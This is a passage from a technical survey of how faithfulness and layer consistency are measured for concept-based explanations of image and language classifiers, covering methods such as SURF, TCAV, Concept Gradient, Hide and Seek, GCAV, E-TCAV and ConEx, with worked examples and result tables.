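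Kumar and Ahuja list the ways earlier work deleted concepts from images: painting the relevant pixels grey, filling them in from their surroundings, masking them, setting network weights to zero, or setting the concept score itself to zero. Nobody has established which method completely removes one concept and leaves the others intact. Deletion can also put the network into states that never occur in normal operation. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on features it should not have used by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. They therefore reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness. That goes rather far, since every causal test changes something, but their objections are a good reason to distrust small differences between curves.

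### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja test whether the explanation can reproduce the network's output, without changing the input. This requires a surrogate, a formula that computes a score for each class from only the concept scores and importances. They argue that the surrogate should be simple, because it represents the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use every part of the explanation, and its scores should be compared with the network's output for all classes, not just the predicted one.

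Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to the last layer of a classifier. Here the score of class i is the dot product of the activations a with a list of weights f_i, plus a constant. Dividing the weights by their length |f_i| splits this into a concept vector and an importance:

score_i = |f_i| · (a · f_i / |f_i|)

SURF puts the concepts from any explanation in the same form:

rebuilt score_i = Σ_k α_ik · p_k

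where p_k is the input's score for concept k and α_ik is the importance of that concept for class i. There is nothing to train.

In the two-unit layer from the first section, the class score 1.5·a1 + 2·a2 has weights (1.5, 2) with length 2.5. The correct explanation is therefore the vector (0.6, 0.8) with importance 2.5. An input with activations (3.5, 2) has a projection of 3.7 on this vector, and multiplying by the importance gives the true score, 2.5 × 3.7 = 9.25. With the correct vector but a wrong importance of 0.4, the rebuilt score is 1.48.

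The surrogate for ICE, a method that finds concepts by factorising activations, would miss that error because it doesn't use the importances. It rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the original last layer. In the example, it computes 3.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.22, 2.96), which the last layer scores as 9.25 whatever importance the explanation gives. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, the small trained network from the completeness score, doesn't use the importances either.

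SURF compares the true and rebuilt outputs in two ways. The score error is the average absolute difference over all classes and test images. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences after both sets of scores are converted into probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability error is 0.2. Each measure can catch errors the other misses, because large score errors may barely change the probabilities, and averaging over many scores can hide a large error on the predicted class.

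### The check with random concepts

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into 101 classes. They knew in advance how the three ranked in faithfulness. The first, correct explanation took its vectors and importances from the weights of the last layer. The second kept those vectors but replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third, the least faithful, used random vectors as well. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network agree on the top class, followed by the probability error.

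| Surrogate | Correct explanation | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate rates random vectors as far more faithful than the correct ones by both figures. This is probably because 101 random directions preserve most of the differences between classes, and a network with a million trainable weights can learn to recover them. If so, the random vectors' high scores reflect the extra network, not the concepts. The correct vectors may have scored poorly because the surrogate failed to learn, since Kumar and Ahuja began training with a step size of 0.1, which is very large for the training method they used. Better tuning could fix the correct vectors' low scores but not the random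 vectors' high ones.

ICE's surrogate gives random vectors a bad score but random importances a perfect one. Only SURF gives both kinds of random explanation a worse score than the correct one, although its probability error is nearly the same for both. Its score error differs more, at 2.70 for random importances and 3.17 for random vectors. With random importances, the rebuilt score of the true class was off by 83% on average, which suggests that most of them were too small. Shuffling the correct importances among the classes would have kept their size right and made a harder test.

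### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concept vectors without labelled examples. Each method found five concepts per class for the same ResNet-50. Two of them, MCD and HU-MCD, represent a concept as a group of directions instead of a single vector. The last row repeats the random vectors from the check, with one vector per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
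|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Training for sparse components | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Factorising activations | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Factorising activations repeatedly | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Maximising completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
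| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random vectors | | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods have a higher score error than random vectors. A surrogate that always returned zero would do about as well as the random vectors, since their error on the true class was as large as the score itself. Such methods looked faithful because their surrogates can still pick the network's top class, as the last column shows. CRAFT's surrogate does so for 91% of images while getting most of the other scores wrong.

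Kumar and Ahuja blame the way most methods find their vectors. A vector for zebras comes only from images the network classifies as zebras, but the surrogate also applies it to photographs of cars, where it may fit badly. Some methods also reach completeness only by including a leftover component that people can't interpret, and the researchers left that component out.

The comparison puts ICE at a disadvantage because its importances are TCAV scores, which weren't designed to be multiplied by a projection. Part of ICE's error is therefore a mismatch of units. An advocate of SURF could reply that readers have no better way to combine the numbers, which is a fair argument against showing them side by side. The ranking of the other classes suggests that units don't explain all of the error. The rank correlation between true and rebuilt scores was 0.09 for ICE and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

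The ranking of the methods also varied between tasks. For predicting face attributes, MCD had the lowest score error, 2.83, compared with 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder. On a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's own estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. In a VGG11, an older image classifier, Kumar and Ahuja found that the sparse autoencoder had the lowest errors but matched the top class for only 62% of images, compared with 94% for ICE.

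Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and both levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when there were few concepts, although it had done better in general in an earlier deletion test.

SURF works only where the rest of the network is linear, so it can't assess vectors from middle layers, including many of those in the zebra and nucleus experiments. It also doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts, so the weights of the last layer score perfectly even though nobody would accept them as an explanation. Kumar and Ahuja therefore ask researchers to report an interpretability study alongside SURF.

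### Larger steps, paths and curved concepts

In middle layers, researchers still depend on some form of sensitivity, and conceptual sensitivity describes only an infinitesimal step. Suppose a class score is max(0, a1 − 2) and the input has a1 = 1. The derivative along the first unit is 0, but adding 3 units of the concept raises the score to 2. The finite step that Pfau and colleagues use would find this effect:

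s = f(a + αv/|v|) − f(a)

Here f is the class probability and α is the length of the step. The result changed little with the step length. On the tissue slides, the measure ordered 81% of image pairs correctly with a step of 0.1 and between 88% and 94% with steps of 1, 10 and 100. The derivative's figure of 45% comes from one early layer. In three later layers it ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 83% to 91% for the finite step. So the derivative is least reliable where many non-linear layers remain above it.

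The opposite problem occurs near the output. If only a linear classifier follows the layer, every input has the same derivative, so any vector, including a random one, has a TCAV score of 0 or 1 unless it is perpendicular to the class weights. An extreme score in the last layer is therefore no evidence of a meaningful concept, and a test against random vectors has to account for this.

A finite step forwards can still miss a concept's influence if the score has already levelled off. Suppose the class score is min(a1, 2) and the input has a1 = 5. The derivative is 0 and adding more of the concept changes nothing, yet removing the concept would lower the score from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients, a method first developed for pixels, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. From a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for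 the first two units and 0 for the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the result is 0.4 × 5 = 2, the full effect. From a baseline of 3 the result would be 0, so it depends on which value the analyst treats as the absence of the concept. For a single concept, the integral equals the change in score between the baseline and the input. The path matters when several concepts change at once, because it affects how the change in score is divided among them.

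All these measures assume that the concept is a straight direction. Pfau and colleagues tested this by comparing activations before and after they edited an image. By their measure, the best single direction captured 37% to 84% of the change for contrast, depending on the layer, but only 24% to 44% for clothing textures. On the clothing images, their finite step ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for the derivative. A better step along one direction can't correct for a concept that shifts different images' activations in different directions.

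Suppose the activations of the reference images lie near the centre of a two-unit layer and those of the concept images lie in a ring around them. The difference of means is zero, and no flat boundary separates the groups. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use a classifier with a curved boundary, which could be a circle here. They then measure how many of a class's examples fall inside the concept's region. This solves the problem of detecting the concept but doesn't test whether the output depends on it.

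*Concept Gradient*, by Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023), keeps the idea of sensitivity and drops the straight line. The analyst trains a function g that predicts the strength of the concept from the activations and computes

sensitivity = (∇h · ∇g) / |∇g|²

Concept Gradient measures how much the class score h changes per unit of change in the concept, along the direction in which the concept grows fastest at that input. In the ring example, suppose the concept's strength g is a1² + a2² and h is three times that. The derivative of h along the fixed vector (1, 0) is 6·a1, which is positive on the right of the ring and negative on the left, so the TCAV score is about 0.5. Concept Gradient gives 3 for every image. If g is linear and its weight vector has length 1, Concept Gradient equals the ordinary conceptual sensitivity. Because it is still a derivative, it also misses saturated concepts.

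### Hiding the concept in the image

All the measures so far need access to the network's activations. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, go back to editing the input, so their method also works on black-box models, which let a user see outputs only. To measure how much a classifier relies on smiling when it predicts "male", the method proceeds as follows:

1. Turn the phrase "photo of a person smiling" into a vector with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Adjust the vectors of all the concepts so that they are perpendicular to one another.
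2. Pick the 50 images closest to the vector from a collection without concept labels.
3. Split each image into patches and select those whose similarity to the vector is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, about 7% of them.
4. Hide these patches with the filling, out of seven kinds such as blur, black or noise, that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
5. Subtract the predicted probability for the masked image from the probability for the original.

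This difference is the concept's attribution for one image. If hiding the mouth lowers the probability of "male" from 0.8 to 0.7, the attribution is 0.1. For a whole collection, the researchers average the differences and divide by their standard deviation, which lowers the scores of concepts with noisy results. As with the bidirectional relevance score for cell nuclei, this division can give a high score to a tiny effect if it is consistent across images.

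Tokas and colleagues compared their scores with a ground truth they obtained by blacking out the region of the concept. Human annotators outlined the regions in celebrity faces, and a segmentation model outlined them in everyday scenes. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and this ground truth for three networks. The bottleneck column gives the result for the best of three post-hoc concept bottleneck models, the type of classifier from the bird test, here trained to imitate the network.

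| Images | Network | TCAV | Best bottleneck | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Faces | Vision transformer | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Faces | ConvNeXt | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Scenes | ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Scenes | Vision transformer | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Scenes | ConvNeXt | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Hide and Seek comes first in every row, but the ground truth is also computed by masking a region and recording the change in probability. If black patches confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the concept, the method and the ground truth share the error. Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion also apply to both. Hide and Seek's advantage also depends on SigLIP. When CLIP replaced SigLIP and the other settings stayed the same, the correlation for faces and ResNet-18 was 0.24, below TCAV's.

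The researchers acknowledge the similarity and added a test that doesn't use masking as its benchmark. They painted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, on a share of the training images, and trained a network at each of 11 levels from 0% to 100%. The more often the block appears, the more a network can rely on it, and the less the real concepts should matter. Hide and Seek's average attribution followed this decline, with correlations of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant, and each bottleneck model had a negative correlation on at least one dataset. This is better evidence for the method than the table, but it concerns the average over all concepts, while Tokas and colleagues advise users to read the ranking of individual concepts.

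The method needs only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to systems that don't classify. Hiding a tie made captions less male in nine of ten captioning models, and hiding a cake made them less female in seven. Another model outlines crop fields from two satellite images, one taken at planting and one at harvest. Hiding areas of complex cultivation in either image changed almost nothing, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The researchers conclude that the model has learned that such areas change with the seasons, but a simpler possibility is that each image alone carries enough information. Any method that removes one thing at a time will underrate a concept if the same information is available elsewhere in the input. The Shapley value is meant to handle this case.

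Tokas and colleagues name two limits. Similar concepts, such as "dog" and "canine", can have nearly the same vector even after the adjustment, so hiding one hides the other. This is another form of the entanglement problem seen with the planted marks. The second limit is that a concept has to occupy a place in the image, which rules out concepts such as lighting or happiness.

### Reliability and validity

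Measures of faithfulness often disagree, so researchers have borrowed methods from psychology to judge them. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) evaluated each measure as a psychologist would a questionnaire, by its reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to).

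They tested seven faithfulness measures on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each measure changes the activations, either by a tiny step along the concept vector or by removing the concept with the formula

a′ = a − (v · a / v · v) · v

and records the effect on the training loss, on the whole distribution of predicted words, or on the score of the correct or predicted word. Removing the concept (1, 0) from activations (3.5, 2) leaves (0, 2). They also tested measures of readability, which estimate how easily people can grasp a concept. One asks a language model to guess a concept's activations from a written description of it, and others compute how similar in meaning the words that activate the concept most are.

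For reliability, they ran each measure twice and correlated the results, and they compared results across subsets of the text with Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = J / (J − 1) · [1 − (sum of the variances of the J subset scores) / (variance of their total)]

If two subsets score the concepts identically, their total has four times the variance of one subset, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the subsets are unrelated and equally variable, alpha is 0. Li and colleagues required an alpha of 0.9, which four measures failed to reach: the language model's guesses, the effect of a tiny step on the training loss, and two readability scores based on how often words occur together.

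Validity is harder to establish because the true faithfulness of a concept is unknown. Readability measures can be compared with the ratings of three human judges, whose pairwise rank correlations averaged about 0.76. The best automatic measures had correlations of 0.56 and 0.67 with those ratings. For faithfulness, the researchers could only check whether the measures agreed with one another, and the correlations averaged about 0.5. Measures that used the same type of change and a similar output agreed best, at about 0.9. Measures based on a tiny step and on full removal had a correlation of about 0.6 when both used the score of the same word, but only 0.15 when one used the correct word's score and the other used the loss.

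Such agreement is weak evidence of validity, because measures that push activations along the same vector can be wrong in the same way. A measure can also be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. For example, ICE's surrogate gives random importances a perfect score every time. Li and colleagues studied mainly one layer of a model with 70 million parameters, and they say their conclusions could change for larger models.

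Later work has added more tests. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) revisits completeness. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) perturbs the input, fits a simple local model to the shifts in each concept's response, and scores the explanation by how well that model fits and how little it varies between runs. Its faithfulness score is the correlation between how strongly a perturbation affects the concept and how much the concept's response changes. This score tests whether the response follows the concept in the input, so a network could score well without using the concept to choose a class.

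## One concept across layers and architectures

Most of the tests so far concern one layer of one network at a time. An analyst may also want to know whether two networks, or two layers of one network, treat stripes in the same way. Comparing the concept vectors directly doesn't work. A position in the last grid of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, while a token in a common vision transformer has 768, so the two concept vectors have no dot product. Direct comparison can fail even when the layers are the same size. Suppose a layer has two units and its vector for stripes is (1, 0). If someone swaps the units, along with the weights that read them in the next layer, the network's outputs stay the same, but the vector becomes (0, 1) and its cosine with the old vector is 0.

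Measurements made on the same inputs can be compared across networks. The analyst can compute a vector in each network from the same concept and reference sets, then compare the vectors' held-out accuracies, their TCAV scores or their rankings of the same photographs. If three photographs project to 1, 2 and 4 in one network and to 10, 30 and 35 in the other, both vectors rank them the same way, even if the units differ. A transfer test goes further by converting one network's activations into the other's and checking whether the concept is preserved.

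### Two layers of one network

Within one network, the layers in between already convert the lower layer's activations into the higher layer's. *Explaining Explainability* calls this conversion f and uses it to define when two vectors have the same meaning. A vector v1 in the lower layer and a vector v2 in the higher layer are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v1) = f(a) + v2

Adding the concept in either layer then has the same effect on everything above. If f only multiplies by a matrix M and adds a constant, v2 = M·v1 satisfies the equation. But most layers include a non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Suppose the concept adds 2 to a unit just before this step. An activation of 3 becomes 5, so the output rises by 2. An activation of −1 becomes 1, so the output rises by 1, and an activation of −4 becomes −2, so the output stays at 0. No fixed v2 can match all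 three changes.

Nicolson and colleagues proved a general version for smooth functions. A consistent pair exists only if f is a linear function plus a part that repeats with period v1. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form. For any other f, the proof rules out a match that is exact on every input, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch is.

To test whether a concept vector has the same effect in different layers, researchers computed vectors for stripes in two layers of a ResNet-50. They added each vector to its layer's activations, scaled to 1% of the activations' average length, and measured the distance between the two results in the higher layer. The distance was above zero but smaller than for vectors trained on random photographs, so the two stripe vectors have something in common. When the researchers used gradient descent to find the higher-layer vector that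 best matched the lower-layer one, the distance shrank but stayed above zero. One possible reason is that the same example pictures yield a different version of the concept in each layer. In DeepDream images, the vector for "car" produced box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

TCAV scores can therefore disagree between layers even though the network computes a single output. A tiny step along v1 moves the higher layer's activations along J·v1, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at that input. By the chain rule,

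sensitivity in the lower layer along v1 = sensitivity in the higher layer along J·v1

If two layers give sensitivities of opposite sign, it is because v2 points in a different direction from J·v1. The network may have re-encoded the concept between the layers, or the classifier may have returned a tilted vector in one of them. The scores alone are not enough to determine which.

### How often the layers disagree

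In a network trained on Elements, a dataset of synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. A classifier recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so both encoded the concept. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity, although held-out accuracy for stripes was above 96% in all of them. In the melanoma network, two vectors for rulers in the photograph gave contradictory results, although their accuracies differed by less than 1%. High accuracy therefore does not show which layer an analyst should trust.

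To count such cases, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score:

consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. If six of eight layers are above that average, p is 0.75 and the consistency is 0.5. If the layers split evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of a concept and a class in ResNet-50. If each of eight layers fell on either side by the toss of a coin, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than chance would produce. Still, 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.5 or less. The measure records only the side of the baseline, so scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as full agreement.

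Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers. This exposes disagreement between layers but doesn't resolve it, and other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a layer.

### One vector for all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found that TCAV scores vary widely between the layers of GoogLeNet. For zebras, the score for stripes averaged 0.78 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the score for dots averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.22. In the mixed4e layer, every texture they tested had a high score, so an analyst who picked that layer would conclude that dots matter for recognizing zebras.

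Their remedy is a single global concept activation vector (GCAV), which they build in four steps:

1. For each layer, train a small network that compresses the layer's concept vectors into a code of fixed length (4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet), and a decoder that expands the code again.
2. Train another network to adjust the codes, so that codes for one concept from different layers become similar and differ from the codes of vectors trained on random photographs.
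3. Combine the adjusted codes from all layers into one code, using attention to weight the layers.
4. Expand this code with each layer's decoder, and compute the TCAV score in each layer with the resulting vector.

The training in step 3 minimises a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a penalty that grows with the angle between the expanded vectors and the original ones.

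The table compares three image classifiers. The spread is the standard deviation of the score across layers, averaged over the nine texture-class pairs that He and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the average score for zebras with the global vector.

| Network | Spread, separate vectors | Spread, global vector | Stripes | Zigzags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
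| ResNet50V2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The fall in spread is not evidence that the global vector is more accurate, because GCAV's training minimises that same spread. The weights in step 3 determine how much spread remains. For stripes in GoogLeNet, it was 0.04 when the variance was weighted three times as heavily as the penalty, and 0.17 when the weights were equal, close to the 0.19 of the separate vectors. When He and colleagues dropped the penalties that keep the vectors close to the originals, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, which made them stable but uninformative about the concept.

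He et al. write that the method keeps high scores for meaningful concepts and lowers them for irrelevant ones. The table supports this for GoogLeNet, but in the other two networks zigzags score at least as high as stripes with the global vector. Zigzags resemble stripes, and the separate vectors also gave the two similar scores in those networks, so the result may reflect the networks rather than the method. A test on a network for which the correct score is known, such as one trained on Elements, would show whether the global score is more accurate than the separate ones.

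In a test that doesn't depend directly on the spread, He and colleagues altered the example pictures of dots so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer moved towards those of stripes. The ordinary TCAV score for dots in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score with the global vector rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the increases were closer: the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global one from 0.37 to 0.53. In this one case, the global vector therefore reduced the effect of an attack on a single layer.

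### The last layer as a stand-in

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much TCAV scores disagree across layers, then addresses the disagreement. It uses the layer just before the output as the reference, because every input there has the same sensitivity to the concept and the TCAV score is therefore 0 or 1. Computing this score takes one dot product, of the class weights and the concept vector, and requires no gradients or images of the class.

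To find out whether this score can stand in for earlier layers, they define the agreement between a layer and the last one:

agreement = average over concepts of (1 − |difference between the two TCAV scores|)

If two concepts score 0.9 and 0.3 in an earlier layer and 1 and 0 in the last layer, the agreement between the layers is 0.8. If every concept scored 0.5 in the earlier layer and either 0 or 1 in the last, the agreement would be 0.5. An agreement well below 0.5 means that the two layers' scores contradict each other.

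Aslam and colleagues tested five late layers in each of three convolutional networks on four image collections, for 60 combinations in total. Agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 combinations with the pattern vector, the difference of means that did best on planted marks, and in 35 with the weights of a support vector machine. The pattern vector's scores also varied less between reruns in most cases.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed by the architecture. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, the reference layer is the last grid averaged over positions. Because averaging is linear, a pattern vector computed from the same pictures must give the same sensitivity in both layers, and the reported agreement was 1.00 on three of the four collections. The informative results come from lower layers, and they are mixed. On ImageNet photographs, the pattern vector's agreement in ResNet-50 fell from 1.00 in the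 last block to 0.66 one block earlier and to 0.24 three blocks before that. The support vector machine's vector agreed better there, and Aslam and colleagues recommend it for such data.

In DenseNet-121, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, agreement on photographs of faces was 0.20 in the layer nearest the output and 1.00 in the layer before it. An analyst relying on the stand-in would therefore get the opposite answer from the nearest layer but the right answer from the one before it. Agreement doesn't always fade smoothly with distance.

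A concept's score can differ between neighbouring layers solely because of how the vector was computed. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on a network that separates blond hair from other hair. In the training photographs, about 99% of blond people wore no necktie, so the network could use neckties as a shortcut. In two late layers of DenseNet-121, the support vector machine's vector gave scores of 0.52 and 0.45 for people who weren't blond, with standard deviations above 0.3 between reruns. The pattern vector gave 1.00 in every layer. Both tests used the same network and photographs, so the disagreement between layers came from the support vector machine.

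E-TCAV saves 13% to 32% of the running time, depending on the layer. But an analyst who looks only at the last layer can't tell whether other layers give different results. A concept that the network uses early and then discards, as AlphaZero may do with threats in chess, might not be detectable in the last layer.

### From feature maps to tokens

Most of the evidence on layers comes from convolutional networks, where flattening or averaging the activation grid gives one vector per image. A vision transformer has a separate vector for each token, and attention mixes information between tokens in every layer, so the token for a patch of grass may later contain information about the zebra next to it.

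Before computing a vector, the analyst has to choose which tokens represent the image, and this choice affects how much of the concept the network seems to contain. Suppose the vector for stripes is (1, 0), two patch tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the summary token has (0, 1). The image's projection onto the vector is 1.5 if the analyst averages the patch tokens, 0 if they use the summary token, and 3 if they use the strongest token, which Goldberg and colleagues found works best for detection.

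The choice also affects attribution. If the classifier reads only the summary token, changing a patch token after the last layer of attention can't change the output. The sensitivity along any vector for patch tokens is therefore exactly 0, however clearly the patches encode the concept. The TCAV score would also be 0, which a reader might mistake for a negative effect. In an earlier layer, the patch tokens can still influence the summary token through attention, so the same test may find an effect.

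There are still few attribution scores for transformers. Aslam and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on toxic comments with the concepts "insult", "obscene" and a neutral one. RoBERTa's final classifier contains a non-linear step, so they used the point after that step as the reference layer. The pattern vector's scores agreed perfectly with the reference layer in all five earlier layers they tested, while the support vector machine's agreement was between 0.44 and 0.70. These results cover only three concepts, which is too few to generalise from.

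Nicolson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Elements classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". Its TCAV scores differed between left and right versions of a concept, but much less than in a ResNet-50. The researchers call this result preliminary. The transformer may be less sensitive to position, or its tokens may make position harder to capture in a vector.

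### ConEx on five networks

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, computed concept vectors for both kinds of network without asking people to collect pictures. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. The method discards attributes that are rare or that together cover little of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each vector is the mean activation over 100 outlined regions that show the concept, minus the mean over 100 regions that show other concepts.

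Convolutional networks and transformers need different ways to isolate a region of an image. Blacking out the rest of the image would create artificial edges that a convolutional network would respond to. ConEx therefore tracks which activations at every layer come from inside the region's outline and keeps only those. For a transformer, ConEx processes the whole image and averages the tokens of the patches that overlap the region. Elisha and colleagues report that this average gave better vectors than the summary token.

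The ConEx paper measures quality in two ways. Vector-concept match is the average cosine between a vector and the activations of held-out regions that show its concept. Concept-class match is the average cosine between a vector and the gradient of a related class score. This is almost the same as the measure Huang and colleagues call concept-to-class accuracy. For both measures, the table gives the value for ConEx before the slash and the value for the best of three earlier automatic concept-finding methods after it. The class match is multiplied by 100, as in the paper.

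| Network | Type | Vector-concept match | Concept-class match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.68 / 0.56 | 28.0 / 23.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 0.69 / 0.57 | 27.6 / 22.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | 0.67 / 0.56 | 27.4 / 22.3 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.53 / 0.42 | 18.4 / 12.3 |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 0.51 / 0.41 | 17.9 / 11.8 |

ConEx scored best in every network and also did best on the concept version of the insertion and deletion tests. The comparison somewhat favours ConEx, because the held-out regions were outlined by the same procedure as its own example regions. Elisha and colleagues note that the transformers scored lower than the convolutional networks, and attribute this to the difficulty of working with patches.

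The convolutional vectors in the table come from the last convolutional layer, but the transformer vectors come from the sixth layer, about halfway up, so the table can't establish that transformers encode concepts less well. Concepts may be less developed halfway up, and the gradient has to pass through several more non-linear layers. Computing the convolutional vectors halfway up as well, or the transformer vectors near the output, would help separate the effect of architecture from the effect of layer choice.

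Vector-concept match is also hard to compare across networks because it partly reflects how far a layer's activations lie from zero, which can differ between architectures. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and regions with the concept have average activations of (4, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.97. If we add 10 to the second unit for every input and cancel this in the next layer, the network's outputs and the vector stay the same, but the average activations become (4, 11) and the cosine falls to 0.34. Subtracting the layer's average activations first would remove this effect. Comparing how well projections onto the vector separate regions with and without the concept would also remove it.

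Concept-class match has the same weaknesses as concept-to-class accuracy, so it is a poor measure of vector quality.

### Translating between models

All these studies compare networks through scores. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, instead ask whether two models have the same concepts, and separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Their method gives each model a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns activations into a list of concept strengths, called a code, and its decoder turns the code back into activations. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same input, then

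translation error = average of |decoder_B(encoder_A(a)) − b|²

consistency error = average of |encoder_A(a) − encoder_B(b)|²

Translation succeeds if model A's code, passed through model B's decoder, reproduces model B's activations. Concept consistency requires the two models' codes to match, so that each index refers to the same concept in both.

Consistency and translation imply each other if both autoencoders reproduce their own activations perfectly and no two codes decode to the same activations. Sparse autoencoders generally don't meet the second condition, because they have more concepts than the layer has units. Suppose decoder B adds up two concept strengths, and the codes for one input are (1, 0) from model A and (0, 1) from model B. Both decode to 1, so the translation error is 0, but the consistency error is 2. Whether the models appear to share concepts therefore depends on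 which error the analyst measures.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested the relation between translation and consistency on synthetic and real data and found that training for one doesn't reliably produce the other. Their benchmark therefore scores them separately. The translation score measures how well one model's concepts describe and change the other model's activations, and the consistency score measures whether the two models' concepts match. A third score measures how good the concepts are within each model, because poor concepts can also match.

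A human study tested the combined alignment score, which is the average of the translation and consistency scores. Participants saw the images that most strongly activate a concept in one model and picked which of two other sets came from the matching concept in the second model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for concepts trained without alignment. If people were right half the time without alignment, they would be right about 73% of the time with it. The odds for well-aligned concepts were also 1.5 times as high as for concepts that were good within each model but poorly aligned, so the score reflects differences that people can see.

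Training for alignment usually requires paired data, in which both models process the same inputs. Without pairs, a method can only match the overall distributions of codes. It could then confuse two concepts that each appear in 10% of photographs with similar strengths, because swapping them would not change the distribution. On real data, Dhimoila and colleagues found that methods without pairs failed to match individual inputs, but that pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough when combined with distribution matching.

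Finding the same concept in two models is not evidence that both use it. The models could have identical codes for stripes while only one of them relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

### Differences between networks and between methods

We can attribute a difference in results to the networks only if the example pictures, the type of vector and the position of the layer are the same for both. The planted-mark experiments nearly met this condition, because Pahde and colleagues used the same marks and vectors in three networks, so the different TCAV results for ResNet18 probably reflect the network itself. The DenseNet-121 result for neckties, by contrast, disagreed because of the type of vector, since changing only that removed the disagreement. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers in ConEx remains unexplained, because the layer and the way of isolating a region changed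 along with the architecture.

The differences between architectures in GCAV's results are also hard to interpret. On average, separate vectors varied more in GoogLeNet than in the other two networks, but not for every concept. The networks have different numbers of layers, and a standard deviation over layers depends on which layers the analyst includes. A low spread in ResNet50V2 could mean that the network treats textures evenly or that the included layers are similar.

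Even a well-matched comparison usually involves only one trained copy of each architecture. Copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting points can also score differently, so a gap between one ResNet-50 and one ViT-Base may have nothing to do with convolution or attention. Separating the effect of architecture from that of the random starting point requires several copies of each. A study presented at DYCOPS 2025, a process control conference, covered 48 models under domain shift, which means testing on data that differ from the training data. Domain shift is another possible cause of a gap, because new data can change the activations, and therefore the concept vector, even when the network's weights stay the same.

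## Five hundred concepts in a language model

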